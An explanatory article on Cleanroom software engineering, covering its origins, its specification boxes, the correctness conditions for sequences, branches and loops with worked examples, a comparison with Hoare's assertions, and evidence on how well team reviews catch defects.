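# Cleanroom software engineering and correctness verification by human reasoning

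## What Cleanroom development is

Cleanroom software engineering is a method of developing software in which programmers check their code by reasoning about it instead of running it. Harlan Mills, a mathematician at IBM, devised it with colleagues around 1980. The programmers meet as a team and reason through each piece of a program until everyone agrees that it meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do for every permitted input. A separate group then runs the program for the first time. The group picks test cases at random from a model of expected use and estimates from the results how long the program will run before it fails.

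IBM teams and a group at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center used Cleanroom to build working systems in the 1980s and early 1990s, and they reported few defects. One question is whether the low numbers resulted from the method or from how defects were counted. A newer question is whether people could review AI-written software the same way, by checking an argument that the program is correct, and how much skilled time that would take.

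### What programmers may not do

Programmers ordinarily write some code, run it, look at what went wrong, change the code and run it again. Unit testing, usually done by the person who wrote the code, means running small parts of a program on chosen inputs. Debugging means tracing a wrong result to its cause and repairing the code. In *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software*, Mills's IBM colleague Linger said that on large projects, programmers tested and debugged their own parts in private. They debugged again as the parts were combined into components, subsystems and whole systems, and left customers to find the remaining errors. Linger was promoting Cleanroom as the alternative, so his description is unflattering, but the basic cycle is familiar to programmers.

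Cleanroom developers are not allowed to run their code. In stricter arrangements, they are not allowed to compile it either, that is, translate it into instructions for the machine, a step that also exposes misspelled names and missing commas. Green, Kouchakdjian and colleagues (1990) reported in *The Cleanroom Case Study in the Software Engineering Laboratory* that developers at NASA's Goddard center worked at desks and on personal computers, had no access to the mainframe, and passed their files on floppy disks to the testers, who compiled them. More than 90 percent of the mistakes exposed by the first compilation were typing slips. Developers who were unsure how a mainframe feature behaved had to search the manuals or ask a colleague, which could take longer than trying it out.

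The main complaint against private debugging was that fixes introduce new defects. In *Zero-Defect Software*, Mills (1993) used data that E. N. Adams had gathered at IBM to put the rate at 15 percent of fixes or more. Mills attributed this to programmers trying to get the right output for the case that failed, rather than trying to make the code right for every case. Adams studied large IBM products, so it is less clear that the same rate holds for someone fixing a short routine written that morning.

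Mills compared the change to touch typing. The first generation of typists watched the keys, and typing without looking seemed absurd until people trained for it. Mills expected trained programmers to adapt in a similar way, but evidence from projects is needed to show whether they can.

### The name and where the method came from

The name comes from chip manufacturing, where workers assemble integrated circuits in dust-free rooms because dust can ruin them. Dyer and Mills (1981), in *Cleanroom Software Development*, borrowed it because they mainly wanted to "deny entry for defects" during development. Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, made preventing defects the first priority and removing any that remain the second.

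The ideas behind Cleanroom come from structured programming. In the late 1960s the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra urged programmers to build programs from a few simple forms (one step after another, a choice between branches, a loop) and to give up the "goto" instruction, which jumps to another place in the program. According to Mills and colleagues, Dijkstra's chief motive was to shorten the proofs that programs are correct. Many of the people who spread the idea kept the ban on goto, which is easy to teach, but dropped the proofs. Mills and colleagues thought this lost much of the benefit.

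Mills (1972) addressed the mathematics in *Mathematical Foundations for Structured Programming*, and later Cleanroom papers repeatedly treat a program as a rule for a mathematical function. A program produces the same final data whenever it is given the same starting data, so it pairs each possible start with one end. A sorting program, for instance, pairs every list with the same list in order. Programmers write the pairing they want, called the intended function, beside each piece of code. Reviewers work out the pairing the code actually computes, called its program function, and compare the two by asking a few fixed questions about each sequence, branch and loop. This approach is attractive because, as Linger put it, a program may have many paths to test but only one function to verify.

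Dyer and Mills publicly presented the method on 2 December 1981, at an annual software engineering workshop at Goddard. Their slides already listed the elimination of debugging, and they split the work between a design engineer, who creates the product, and a product engineer, who certifies it. They meant to start with products of 10,000 to 25,000 lines that would run for months or years between failures. Much of the talk concerned who chooses the tests. Dyer and Mills argued that developers who choose their own tests know which parts must work in order to pass, and can omit or neglect the rest. If the tests were random from the outset, developers would not know which parts they could neglect.

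Mills, Dyer and Linger brought the method to a wider readership with a September 1987 article in *IEEE Software*. Drawing on three projects of 35,000 to 45,000 lines of code, they reported that human verification, though fallible, could replace debugging.

### One increment, from specification to certification

A Cleanroom team builds a system in increments, which Mills and colleagues found were typically 5,000 to 15,000 lines long. Goddard's first project used six builds of about 5,000 lines each, while the same division normally built 60,000 to 80,000 lines at a time. Users can run each increment, with stubs (short placeholders) standing in for the parts not yet written. The National Academies' *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) describes an increment as a complete cycle of specification, development and verification, with tests that cover all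 the work finished so far.

Linger and Trammell's *Cleanroom Software Engineering Reference Model* (1996) divides the work among specification, development and certification teams, typically of five to eight people each, under one project manager. It allows one person to serve on several teams on small projects, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of independent testers.

The specification team goes first, working with the customer to write down how the software must respond to every possible history of inputs, including mistaken and unlikely ones. It also describes who will use the software and how, and divides the required functions into increments. Who does this work varies. In Linger's account, the development team writes the functional specification unless the project is large, and the certification team writes the description of use. Mills and colleagues asked for early, stable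 specifications, but at Goddard a separate organisation supplied the specifications and kept changing them. A typical system of the kind needed 150 to 200 formal updates during development.

Next the development team designs the increment, splitting each intended function into smaller ones until only code remains, and then reviews the result. Linger and Trammell allow for several outcomes. The team may find no faults. If it does find faults, the developers correct them and the team checks each correction again, along with the code around it. If the intended functions are too vague to check anything against, the developers must rewrite them. If the faults are so many and so serious that correcting them isn't enough, the team stops the review and redesigns the increment.

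Meanwhile, the certification team prepares its tests. Its members know the specification and the expected use, but nothing about the program's internal design. After the development team finishes its review, the certification team compiles and runs the increment and compares each response with the specification.

If a test fails, the testers don't repair the code. They record what they ran and what they saw, and return the problem to the developers, who find the cause and correct it. The development team reviews the correction, and the testers receive a new version. Strictly speaking, this is a new program, and evidence about the old one may not apply to it. Mills wanted certification to start over without using the earlier results, whereas the 1987 article gave a formula for pooling test times across successive versions.

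Developers and testers at Goddard interacted more freely than the rule suggests, in ways that look much like indirect debugging. Developers sometimes asked the testers for extra runs to help locate a fault, and once the project built a special version of the system, with altered code, only to isolate the cause of a failure.

Testing stops when the measurements reach the agreed goals and the current version has shown no failures, or none worth the cost and risk of correcting. The team then certifies the increment, and the customer can try it. If the goals can't be reached with the remaining time and money, the increment goes back to the developers for redesign and another review. Each later increment replaces some of the stubs and goes through the same cycle.

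Some projects have followed this cycle more rigorously than others. Goddard's developers read code line by line in the order of the text, because their training left too little time to learn the harder method of working out what each piece computes. Accounts also differ about the COBOL Structuring Facility, one of IBM's best-known Cleanroom products, which reorganises tangled COBOL programs. Mills and colleagues wrote that its developers verified every control structure in the design in formal, mathematics-based group inspections, but Green and colleagues wrote that the developers used walkthroughs, a less formal kind of group reading, instead of verification. Crediting a project's results to correctness review requires knowing which method its developers used.

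### Defects, failures and defect density

A defect is a mistake in a program's design or text. Writers at IBM mostly call it an error, and those at NASA mostly call it a fault. A failure is an event in which a running program does something its specification does not allow. One defect may cause failures every week, while another may cause none in a lifetime. Mills and colleagues reported that more than half of the defects in IBM's major products had an average of over 1,500 years between failures. Because users experience failures rather than defects, certification teams estimate the mean time to failure (MTTF), the average running time or number of uses before the program fails.

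Projects usually report the defects that reviews find as a density, the number of defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC, or KSLOC at NASA, which counts source lines). The number means little unless one knows when counting began. In Linger's example, an ordinary project reports five errors per KLOC in function testing, which comes after unit testing. Counted from first execution, the figure might be 25 or more, because programmers had already removed the other errors in private. Cleanroom teams count from first execution, which they can do because nobody runs the code privately beforehand.

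Defect density also depends on what is counted. In the tests at Goddard, Green and colleagues counted 3.3 errors per KSLOC, where an "error" meant one recorded change to correct the software. Those errors accounted for 175 separate faults in about 31 KSLOC, or roughly 5.6 faults per KSLOC, which is 70 percent higher than the error density.

### Arguments that people check

A Cleanroom review produces a correctness argument, the spoken or written reasoning that a program meets its specification. Most of this reasoning is never written down. Linger and Trammell describe "mental/verbal proofs" in team reviews, and call for written proofs when lives, a mission or a whole enterprise depend on the software.

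In a formal proof, each step is written in a formal language and follows from earlier steps by a stated rule. A program called a proof checker can therefore test every step mechanically, without any information about what the software is for. A colleague in a review instead judges each step by understanding it, and may get tired or accept a step that only looks obvious.

Cleanroom teams guard against this by requiring every member to agree that each condition holds. As Linger noted, a mistake then survives only if every member gets that condition wrong. This protection is weaker if members tend to make the same mistakes, as people who share a training course and have just heard the same explanation may well do. Mills accepted that some mistakes would get through and thought failures during certification "almost certain", which is why independent testing follows the review.

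In 1987, Mills and colleagues thought that automatic verification of software might become practical one day, but they saw no need to wait for it, because having to argue for correctness already changed how people programmed. Teams wrote more exact specifications and looked for the simplest program that would do the job. When a program looked hard to verify, they were expected to revise it rather than lower the standard of verification.

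## Writing a specification and checking a program against it

Cleanroom teams describe each component three times, each time in more detail. They then check each piece of code against its intended function by answering one, two or three fixed questions. A reader who can follow short programs and school algebra can do this by hand.

### Three descriptions of a component

A black box describes a component entirely from the outside. It pairs each input, together with all the inputs before it, with a response. Linger illustrated this with a pocket calculator. Suppose someone has pressed Clear, 7, 1 and 3, and now presses 6. The display should show 7136. If the person had pressed + after the 3, the display should show only 6. The key alone doesn't settle the response, but the key and the history together do. In symbols, a black box is a function

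    (S, SH) → R

where S is the current input (Linger's word is "stimulus"), SH is the history of earlier inputs and R is the response. Specifiers often write the function as a table. Each row gives an input, a condition on the history and the response that follows. The table has to cover mistakes too, such as pressing + twice. Since it mentions only keys and displays, it leaves the developers free to store numbers however they like.

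Histories can grow without limit, so a program can't keep them all. The state box replaces the history with stored data:

    (S, OS) → (R, NS)

Here OS is the old state and NS the new one. For the calculator, developers might try storing the number on display and a yes-or-no flag for whether the next digit starts a new number. The flag is "no" after Clear 7 1 3 and becomes "yes" after +, so the calculator can handle the 6 correctly in both cases. But entering either 713 + 6 or 713 − 6 leaves 6 on display and the flag at "no", yet pressing = should give 719 in the first case and 707 in the second. A state box is faulty whenever two histories leave the same stored data but need different responses. In this case the developers must also store the earlier number and the pending operation.

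The clear box adds the procedure. When someone presses a digit, if the flag is "yes", the calculator displays that digit and sets the flag to "no". Otherwise it multiplies the displayed number by ten and adds the digit, so pressing 6 turns 713 into 7136. Developers check the state box against the black box, and the clear box against the state box. A clear box may also call other components, each with its own black box, which should be all that a reader of the calling procedure needs to know about that component.

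Mills explained that ordinary descriptions of code are not enough for components that store data between calls, because their responses depend on earlier calls. Developers can describe a routine that stores nothing between calls by describing its parts, but the description of a queue, from which items leave in the order they arrived, also has to cover the earlier calls. The state box, which is the middle description, adds little for routines without memory, and Prechelt marks it as not always useful in his lecture slides on Cleanroom at the Free University of Berlin.

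There is a procedure for writing down a response to every history. Garbett (2003), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, listed all histories of one input, then all histories of two, and so on. For each one, the specifier records the response, marks the history as impossible, or notes that it is equivalent to an earlier history, meaning that every later response will be the same. On the calculator, Clear 7 Clear is equivalent to Clear, so the specifier doesn't need to extend it. The list is complete when there is nothing left to extend, and the histories without an earlier equivalent become the states. Histories with different numbers, such as Clear 7 and Clear 8, are never equivalent, so specifiers have to group inputs, treating "any digit" as one input, or the list never ends.

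Garbett, a software consultant, tried this on a small windowed program that saves the user's work automatically. The list exposed a case the requirements had missed, in which the automatic save fails just as the user asks to open another file. Garbett added a rule that the program must ask before risking the user's edits. Garbett also listed the histories for existing code with pages of logic and found only three states. A new version written from those states worked like the original. The program was small, and large ones rarely simplify this much, but the example shows how much of a program's code can come from piecemeal additions.

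### From an intended function to code

Developers write the clear box by stepwise refinement, splitting its intended function into smaller ones until only code remains. The example below is adapted from one of Linger's. Square brackets hold intended functions, |x| means x without any minus sign, and ":=" means "set the variable on the left to the value on the right".

    [w := the smaller of z and |x|]
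       [y := |x|]
          if x < 0 then y := −x else y := x
       [w := the smaller of z and y]
          if y < z then w := y else w := z

The developer began with the top line, split it into two steps, and then wrote each step as a branch. Reviewers can check the split before any code exists. If y becomes |x|, and w then becomes the smaller of z and y, then w is the smaller of z and |x|, as the top line requires. They then check each branch against the bracketed line just above it, so they never have to think about the whole program at once.

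The code in this example changes y, but the top line mentions only w. If another part of the program still needs the old value of y, the refinement is wrong even though each step looks right. *Structured Programming* (Linger, Mills and Witt, 1979) raises the same problem with swapping x and y through a temporary variable t. The three assignments (t := x, x := y, y := t) swap x and y but also leave the old x in t. The book's design notation therefore has words for introducing a temporary variable and discarding it afterwards. A team can use any convention, as long as everyone knows which variables a piece of code may change. A safe convention is that a variable keeps its value unless the intended function mentions it or the developer has declared it temporary.

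### The correctness conditions

In the table, f is the intended function of the whole piece, g and h are the intended functions of its parts, and p is the test that the program makes. Reviewers must be able to answer yes for every permitted starting state.

| Form of code | Questions for the reviewers |
|---|---|
| Sequence: g, then h | Does g followed by h do f? |
| Branch: if p then g, else h | When p is true, does g do f? When p is false, does h do f? |
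| Loop: while p, do g | Does the loop always end? When p is true, does g followed by f do f? When p is false, does doing nothing do f? |

A sequence therefore has one condition, a branch has two, and a loop has three. If a branch has no "else" part, h does nothing. The small program above has one sequence and two branches, so it has five conditions.

Reviewers check a sequence by following the values from line to line. When this becomes too much to do mentally, Linger and colleagues recommend writing a trace table. The table below follows three obscure-looking assignments, with x₀ and y₀ as the starting values.

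| Assignment | x afterwards | y afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| x := x + y | x₀ + y₀ | y₀ |
| y := x − y | x₀ + y₀ | x₀ |
| x := x − y | y₀ | x₀ |

The last row shows that the code swaps x and y. The work needed to check a single condition varies a great deal. Linger and colleagues also traced eight assignments to four variables, each setting a variable to the sum or difference of two of them. Under Linger's rules this is still a single condition, but the algebra took dozens of lines, and one variable ended as 2x + 7y + 2z.

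### Why the loop rule works

A loop may run twice for one input and two million times for another, so a trace table would need a different length for each. The loop rule avoids this with an equation. If x stands for all the data that the loop uses, then

    f(x) = f(g(x))   when p(x) is true
    f(x) = x         when p(x) is false

Running "while p, do g" has the same effect as testing p once and, if it is true, doing g and then running the same loop again. Linger and colleagues replace that second run of the loop with f, the function the loop is supposed to compute. This leaves a branch, which reviewers already know how to check. The developer has already written down a proposed f, so reviewers only have to check whether it has the same effect as this branch. Working out f from that equation might be very hard, or even impossible.

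Dunlop (1982) gives a short proof in *An Investigation of Functional Correctness Issues*. Suppose the loop starts at x₀, passes through x₁, x₂, ..., and stops at xₙ. The test was true at every value before the last, so the upper line of the equation gives f(x₀) = f(x₁) = ... = f(xₙ). The test is false at xₙ, so the lower line gives f(xₙ) = xₙ. The loop therefore ends at f(x₀), which is the value the developer wanted. The argument holds for any number of passes, so nobody has to follow them individually.

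The proof depends on the loop ending. Consider the loop "while x is at least 0, leave x as it is", started with x at 0 or more. The test never becomes false, so the equation reduces to f(x) = f(x), which every function f satisfies. Reviewers who didn't check termination could wrongly conclude that this loop computes any function. Reviewers usually show that a loop ends by finding a quantity that keeps moving toward a limit. No general procedure can decide whether every program ends, so Linger and colleagues tell programmers to write only loops for which they can determine whether they end.

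The proof also depends on f having a value at each of x₁, x₂ and so on. Dunlop calls a loop closed for a set of data if a run that starts in the set never leaves it. Linger's three questions don't cover this requirement separately, and it is easy to overlook.

### A working loop and a broken one

Linger gives the following loop as an example, for whole numbers x of at least 0:

    [set odd x to 1, even x to 0]
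    while x > 1 do x := x − 2

*Does the loop always end?* Each pass lowers x by 2, and the loop stops once x is 1 or less. It always ends.

*When the test is true, does one pass followed by f have the same effect as f alone?* The test is true when x is 2 or more. Subtracting 2 doesn't change whether x is odd or even, so f gives the same result before and after the pass. The new x is still at least 0, so f applies to it.

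*When the test is false, does doing nothing do f?* The only permitted values are 0 and 1, and the intended function leaves both unchanged, so doing nothing is correct.

All three answers are yes, so the loop is correct for every whole number from 0 up. If the programmer had written "while x > 0" instead, the loop would still end, and doing nothing when the test is false would still be right, because x could only be 0. The middle condition would still need to be checked, now for every x from 1 up.

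| x before the pass | f(x) | x after the pass | f of the new x | Condition holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | no value | no |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | yes |

The condition fails only at x = 1, because one pass leaves any larger number at 0 or above and doesn't change whether it is odd or even. A reviewer who tries only 2, 3 and 4 gets correct answers and approves the broken loop.

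The loop gives the wrong result for every odd number. Starting from 3, it goes to 1 and then to −1. The condition still holds at 3 because it covers only one pass, on the assumption that the rest of the loop does f. An error that affects half of all inputs therefore makes the condition fail at only one value. A programmer who ran the code on 3 would see −1, so checking a correctness condition at a few values can be weaker than running a unit test on the same values. The method works only if reviewers reason about all values of x, and they should look especially hard at the values where the loop's test changes from true to false.

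A reviewer could also miss this error by applying "set odd x to 1" to −1, since −1 is odd. Then f(−1) would be 1, and the condition would appear to hold at x = 1 too. The failure would instead occur at x = −1, where the test is false and doing nothing leaves −1 instead of 1. But the reviewer would have no reason to check −1, because x starts at 0 or more. Dunlop's closure requirement prevents this mistake by having reviewers confirm that a pass has left data that f covers before they use f on it.

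The correct loop also leaves x unchanged if it starts outside the permitted range, at −3 for example, although the intended function doesn't define a result for that case. Linger and colleagues call a program sufficiently correct if it is right for every permitted starting value, whatever it does with others, and completely correct if it also produces no result for any other starting value. Where a caller might supply invalid inputs, they suggest extending the intended function to cover them, typically with an error message, and then checking the program against the extended function.

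### Fifteen conditions for one procedure

Linger's larger example takes a queue of whole numbers and moves the odd ones ahead of the even ones, keeping each group in its original order. The first loop empties the main queue into two temporary queues, one for odd numbers and one for even numbers. The second loop moves the odd numbers back, and the third adds the even numbers behind them.

The procedure has 15 conditions in total. Its three loops account for nine, and the branch that separates odd from even adds two. The other four come from the four sequences, one for the procedure as a whole and one inside each loop.

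A queue of ten numbers has 1,024 patterns of odd and even, and each takes a different path through the code. Because the queue can be any length, no finite set of tests can cover every path, but the 15 conditions do. Reviewers can check the conditions in any order. When they check the sequence at the top, they assume that each loop computes its intended function, and they check that assumption separately. If one loop is wrong, the developers can repair it without redoing the other arguments, as long as its intended function stays the same.

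For the loop that moves the odd numbers back, Linger's intended function adds the odd numbers to the end of whatever the main queue holds and leaves the odd queue empty. The main queue is always empty when the loop starts, so a developer might reasonably write "make the main queue equal to the odd queue" instead. That describes the program correctly but fails the middle condition. After one pass, the first odd number is in the main queue, and applying the shorter function would replace the queue's contents with the remaining odd numbers, losing the first. The code is correct, but the developer has to rewrite the function so that it is true from any pass onward.

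### Comparison with Hoare's assertions

Universities usually teach a different method, which the British computer scientist Tony Hoare published in 1969. It uses assertions, which are statements about the data at particular points in a program. The programmer proves that if one assertion holds before a piece of code runs, another will hold afterwards. For a loop, the programmer has to find an invariant, an assertion that holds every time the program reaches the loop's test.

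In the example with x > 1, a suitable invariant is that x is at least 0 and has the same parity as its starting value. This holds at the start, and each pass preserves it. When the loop stops, x is 0 or 1, so the invariant implies that the result is right. Termination needs a separate argument, as it does in Cleanroom. If the test is changed to x > 0, a pass can take x from 1 to −1, which breaks the invariant, so this proof fails at the same point as the Cleanroom proof.

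Dunlop proved that if a loop is closed for the data that the function f covers, then "f of the current data equals f of the starting data" is an invariant, and that putting this invariant into Hoare's rules produces exactly Mills's conditions. For a loop that follows some starting assignments, one can derive an invariant from a good enough loop function, and vice versa. Dunlop concluded that there is no theoretical reason to prefer either method for such programs.

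With Mills's method, a failed condition on a closed loop means that the loop does not compute the stated function, so either the code or the function must change. With Hoare's method, a proof can also fail because the programmer chose an invariant that was too weak, even though the code and its specification agree. However, Mills's method sometimes requires more detail than the result needs. One of Dunlop's examples adds or subtracts 4 until x lies between 0 and 3, then subtracts 2 if x is more than 1. The result is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. With Hoare's method, the invariant only has to record whether x is odd. A developer using Mills's method piece by piece has to state everything the loop does, which is to find the remainder after division by 4.

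Mills and colleagues conceded that their method is harder to teach at first, but they argued that it scales better because a large program has many variables and only one function. Their evidence was that designers of very large systems who worked this way from the top down seldom had to redo earlier decisions. This supports designing with functions, but it would favor Mills's method over Hoare's only if teams using assertions had to redo earlier decisions more often. The contrast between many variables and one function is also a little misleading, because the single function of a program with 200 variables has to account for all of them.

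### Are the conditions "scale-free"?

Linger called the correctness conditions scale-free. The top level of a large system is still a program made of sequences, branches and loops, although each step may call a subsystem of several thousand lines. Reviewers ask the same questions about it as about a loop that subtracts 2. In Linger's view, checking the upper levels may take more time but needs no additional theory.

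This is true of the questions, but their number grows with the code. The queue procedure has 15 conditions in fewer than 30 lines. At that rate, an increment of 10,000 lines would have more than 5,000. Linger said that reviewers can settle most conditions in a few seconds. That seems plausible for a branch that removes a minus sign, but less so for the eight assignments in the long trace table. Still, growth in proportion to the code is much better than growth in the number of paths, which can double with every extra branch.

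A bigger difficulty is writing the functions. At the top level, reviewers ask whether g followed by h does f. Their answer is only as reliable as the descriptions of g and h, each of which may have to summarize thousands of lines of code. If a description leaves out an effect, the reviewers can reason correctly and still reach a false conclusion. Mills and colleagues pointed out that a function might take three lines of mathematics or 300 lines of English to describe. The reasoning has the same form in both cases, but they accepted that people make more mistakes with the English.

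The method requires a lot of writing, judging by IBM's own projects. The specification text for the COBOL Structuring Facility was about four times as long as the design text, according to Mills and colleagues. Linger described a device controller written in 40,000 lines of C, of which 30,500 were function definitions, or about three lines of description for every other line. Some of this writing would be worthwhile anyway, since it produces documentation, and the controller team found several hardware errors while describing the chips. But estimates of the effort the method takes should include the writing as well as the review.

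Intended functions for loops are particularly hard to write. In Dunlop's example, a program adds up a list by setting a total s and a counter i to 0 and then looping through the items. The function "set s to the sum of the list" is true only at the start of the loop, like the shorter function for the queue. The developer has to write "add to s the sum of the items after position i", which also covers a loop that is partly done. Dunlop observed that programmers often leave out loop functions because they take so much effort, and that most maintenance work concerns programs that never had any. The reviewers then have to work out the function themselves. For one class of programs, finding a suitably general function is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

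### Code that the method handles badly

The conditions assume that each piece of code takes some data, changes it, and passes it on before anything else happens. They also assume that the team knows what each basic operation does. If either assumption fails, the three sets of questions are not enough.

Concurrency, meaning several parts of a program running at the same time, breaks the assumption about order. Suppose two parts each run "x := x + 1". Together they should add 2, but if both read x before either writes to it, x rises by only 1. Reviewers who know the function of each part still can't predict the result without considering how the steps might interleave. Linger allowed concurrent structures in a clear box, but the conditions cover only sequences, branches and loops. Dunlop left out concurrency, jumps and the passing of data between procedures.

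Pointers are variables that hold the location of other data. If two pointers hold the same location, code that sets the value at one to 1 and then the value at the other to 2 leaves only a 2, though it reads as if it leaves both. Arrays, which are numbered lists of items, have a similar problem when two positions turn out to be equal. Mills and colleagues recommended designing with sets, stacks and queues instead, because a program can change these only through a few known operations. The COBOL Structuring Facility used no arrays or pointers in its design. Mills reported that its prototype took 20,000 lines, against an experienced group's estimate of 100,000, though it's hard to know how much of the reduction came from the choice of data structures. Programmers still have to build the queues out of ordinary memory, and the pointer problem returns there, but in a smaller area that a team can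 check once.

The three assignments in the trace table swap x and y by first adding them together, which can fail in computer arithmetic. If the sum exceeds the largest whole number allowed and the machine stops with an error, the swap never finishes. With decimals, rounding may lose a tiny number completely when it is added to a huge one. Mills recognized both problems, and defined an assignment as having one result when it is legal and another, depending on the circumstances, when it is not. He then left out the illegal cases for brevity, but reviewers of real code have to account for them. They can restrict the intended function to numbers whose sum fits, but they must then check that every caller stays within the limit.

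Outside code causes trouble because the team has to rely on somebody else's description of it. Linger reported on an IBM printer application that worked with vendor code offering more than 1,000 functions, and with many of the windowing system's 800 functions. Testers found 5.1 errors per KLOC in the first 6,700 lines. Of these, 3.2 per KLOC, or more than 60 percent, came from the interface to the vendor code or from misunderstandings of the windowing system and the C language. Reviewers could not have settled these matters by studying their own program, and their arguments may have been valid given what they believed about the other code. Linger and colleagues had set this problem aside in their textbook, where they assumed a known specification and a known machine and said they had no simple remedy when either one misbehaved.

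### Redesigning code that is hard to verify

The rule that developers should revise a program that looks hard to verify is often good advice. Swapping x and y with a temporary variable avoids the trace table and overflow warning that the version with three sums needs, and most programmers can see that it works by reading it. Similarly, replacing the loop that subtracts 2 with a single assignment that takes the remainder after dividing by 2 would reduce three conditions to one and remove the boundary at x = 1 where the error appeared.

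The developers of the COBOL Structuring Facility redesigned many of their programs to simplify the correctness arguments. Redesigning a program before any code has run takes relatively little work, because there are no test results to throw away. It may also help maintainers, who have to understand the program in much the same way as reviewers do.

But a simpler program may run too slowly or use too much memory, and some problems are difficult however one approaches them. Sometimes the argument needs changing instead of the program. In Dunlop's example with the steps of 4, the loop looks complicated only when reviewers treat it separately from the branch that follows. If they take the two together, they need to know only that adding or subtracting 4 doesn't change whether a number is odd or even, and that the branch gives the right answer for 0, 1, 2 and 3. Before sending code back for redesign,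 a team could reasonably spend a few minutes looking for a better way to divide up the proof.

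## Running the team review

Cleanroom developers should answer the correctness conditions on their own while they design. The team then answers them all again together, on the theory that several people will rarely make the same mistake about the same condition. This works well only if their mistakes are largely independent, and evidence from NASA and from an experiment with programmers suggests that they often aren't.

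### From handout to approval

In Linger and Trammell's reference model, the development team holds the review, and the specification team stays available to answer questions. The reviewers need the design with its intended functions, the specification, and the architecture, which is the overall plan the design has to fit. Everybody's work counts as a draft until the team agrees it is correct.

The *Cleanroom Pamphlet* (US Air Force Software Technology Support Center, 1995) reprints an article by Hausler, Linger and Trammell on how IBM ran review meetings for AOEXPERT/MVS, a product that predicts and prevents operating problems on mainframes. Reviewers received the material at least 48 hours ahead and had to read it before the meeting. A moderator kept the meeting to the method and made sure that someone recorded every issue. The author usually led the team through the design. A "key reviewer",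 typically the leader of the component's team, also attended, as did people whose components connected to the design.

The team first checks the black box for gaps and contradictions, then compares the state box with it, and then goes through the clear box one structure at a time. Suppose a branch has the intended function "set z to the larger of x and y". The author might ask whether setting z to x does this when x is greater than y, and everyone answers. The author then asks whether setting z to y does it when x is not greater than y. A careful reviewer will consider the case where x equals y before saying yes. For code that goes beyond the three basic forms, such as a lock on a shared resource, Linger and Trammell recommend that the team work out suitable conditions once and reuse them.

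Shipman (1996), in *Verifying a Cleanroom procedure*, preferred a panel of three or four trained peers. The procedure's author may fix trivial faults on the spot. If the panel finds anything bigger, the author reworks the procedure and brings it back for another review.

The team records faults and suggested improvements in a report and decides on corrective actions. When it reviews a correction, it also rechecks the surrounding code, because the correction may change a variable that the intended function doesn't mention. If the intended function changes, the team has to revisit every place that relies on it.

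Where critical software calls for written proofs, the team reviews them as it would review code and keeps them with the design.

Teams new to the method tend to underestimate how exact the designs must be. On AOEXPERT/MVS, many early designs described normal operation precisely but left out errors and unexpected inputs, so reviewers couldn't tell whether the correctness conditions held. The managers arranged a demonstration in which a five-member team reviewed a senior programmer's real design for about three hours while some 45 colleagues followed in their own copies. The design failed the review, and the number of changes it needed surprised most of the audience.

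### Confirming correctness and hunting for defects

According to Green and colleagues, IBM's Cleanroom reviews were meant to confirm that the design was correct. Most teams that review code look for defects instead. The consultancy Process Impact describes inspections and similar reviews as ways for someone other than the author to examine a product "with the specific intent of finding errors in it". Inspectors often use a checklist of common mistakes, such as variables with no starting value. NASA recommends peer reviews or inspections for all software that affects safety or mission success.

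The difference between a checklist review and a Cleanroom review matters most when reviewers find nothing. Parnas and Lawford warn in *The Role of Inspection in Software Quality Assurance* that it is very easy to review code and fail to notice significant errors. A program can pass every item on a checklist, such as whether each variable has a starting value, and still compute the wrong result. Cleanroom reviewers take their questions from the program's intended functions, so if they correctly answer yes to every question, the program does what those functions describe. The team can also count the conditions it has to check, so it knows when it has finished.

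A checklist can still help reviewers catch problems that the conditions don't cover. If an intended function doesn't specify speed or who may read a file, reviewers have no reason to ask about either unless a checklist includes it. Reviewers who expect to confirm that something is correct may also do so too easily. Linger reported that an IBM team building a database transaction processor found verification reviews far more effective than traditional inspections at detecting errors. This is encouraging, but it was the team's own judgment and not a controlled comparison.

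### The case for unanimity

Under the unanimity rule that Linger described, one reviewer who recognizes that a condition is false can stop the error. The rule's protection depends on how often all the reviewers misjudge the same condition.

Suppose a condition is false, and each of five reviewers has a 10 percent chance of accepting it anyway. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five accept it is

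    0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. Linger doesn't do this multiplication, but the claim that unanimous agreement leaves software "at or near zero defects" seems to need something like it.

Independence means that if one reviewer gets a condition wrong, the next is no more likely than usual to get it wrong too. But conditions vary in difficulty, so even if no reviewer copies another, multiplying their average miss rates underestimates how many false conditions get through. Suppose nine in ten false conditions are easy, and each reviewer misses them 5 percent of the time, while one in ten is hard, and each reviewer misses it 55 percent of the time. Each reviewer still misses 10 percent on average. But all five will miss a hard one about 5 percent of the time, so about 1 false condition in 200 gets through, 500 times as many as multiplying the averages predicts. Nearly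 all the surviving faults are hard ones, and a sixth reviewer would catch a little less than half of them.

If the whole team misunderstands what a piece of outside code does, every member may be almost certain to accept a false condition, and adding reviewers who share the misunderstanding won't help.

### What two readers missed at Goddard

NASA's first Cleanroom project gives a rough idea of how many faults individual readers miss. Developers at Goddard read each other's code separately and marked the faults. Green and colleagues reported that readers found 30 executable faults (faults in the code, not its comments) per thousand source lines of code. Only 28.5 percent of these were found by both readers. Green and colleagues concluded that two readers were more effective than one, but so little overlap also suggests that two were not enough.

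Suppose the two readers were independent and equally good, and each found a share p of the faults present. Both would find p² of the faults, and at least one reader would find 2p − p². The overlap is then

    p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p) = 0.285

which gives p = 0.44. Each reader would have missed 56 percent of the faults, and both would have missed 0.56 × 0.56, or about 31 percent. If the 30 faults per KSLOC were the other 69 percent, about 13 per KSLOC remained. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, from how many animals turn up in two separate catches.

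The assumption that readers are equally skilled introduces little error. Green and colleagues saw no consistent difference between readers, and unequal readers would have left fewer faults. If one had found 60 percent of the faults and the other 35 percent, the overlap would have been about the same, and between 10 and 11 faults per KSLOC would have remained.

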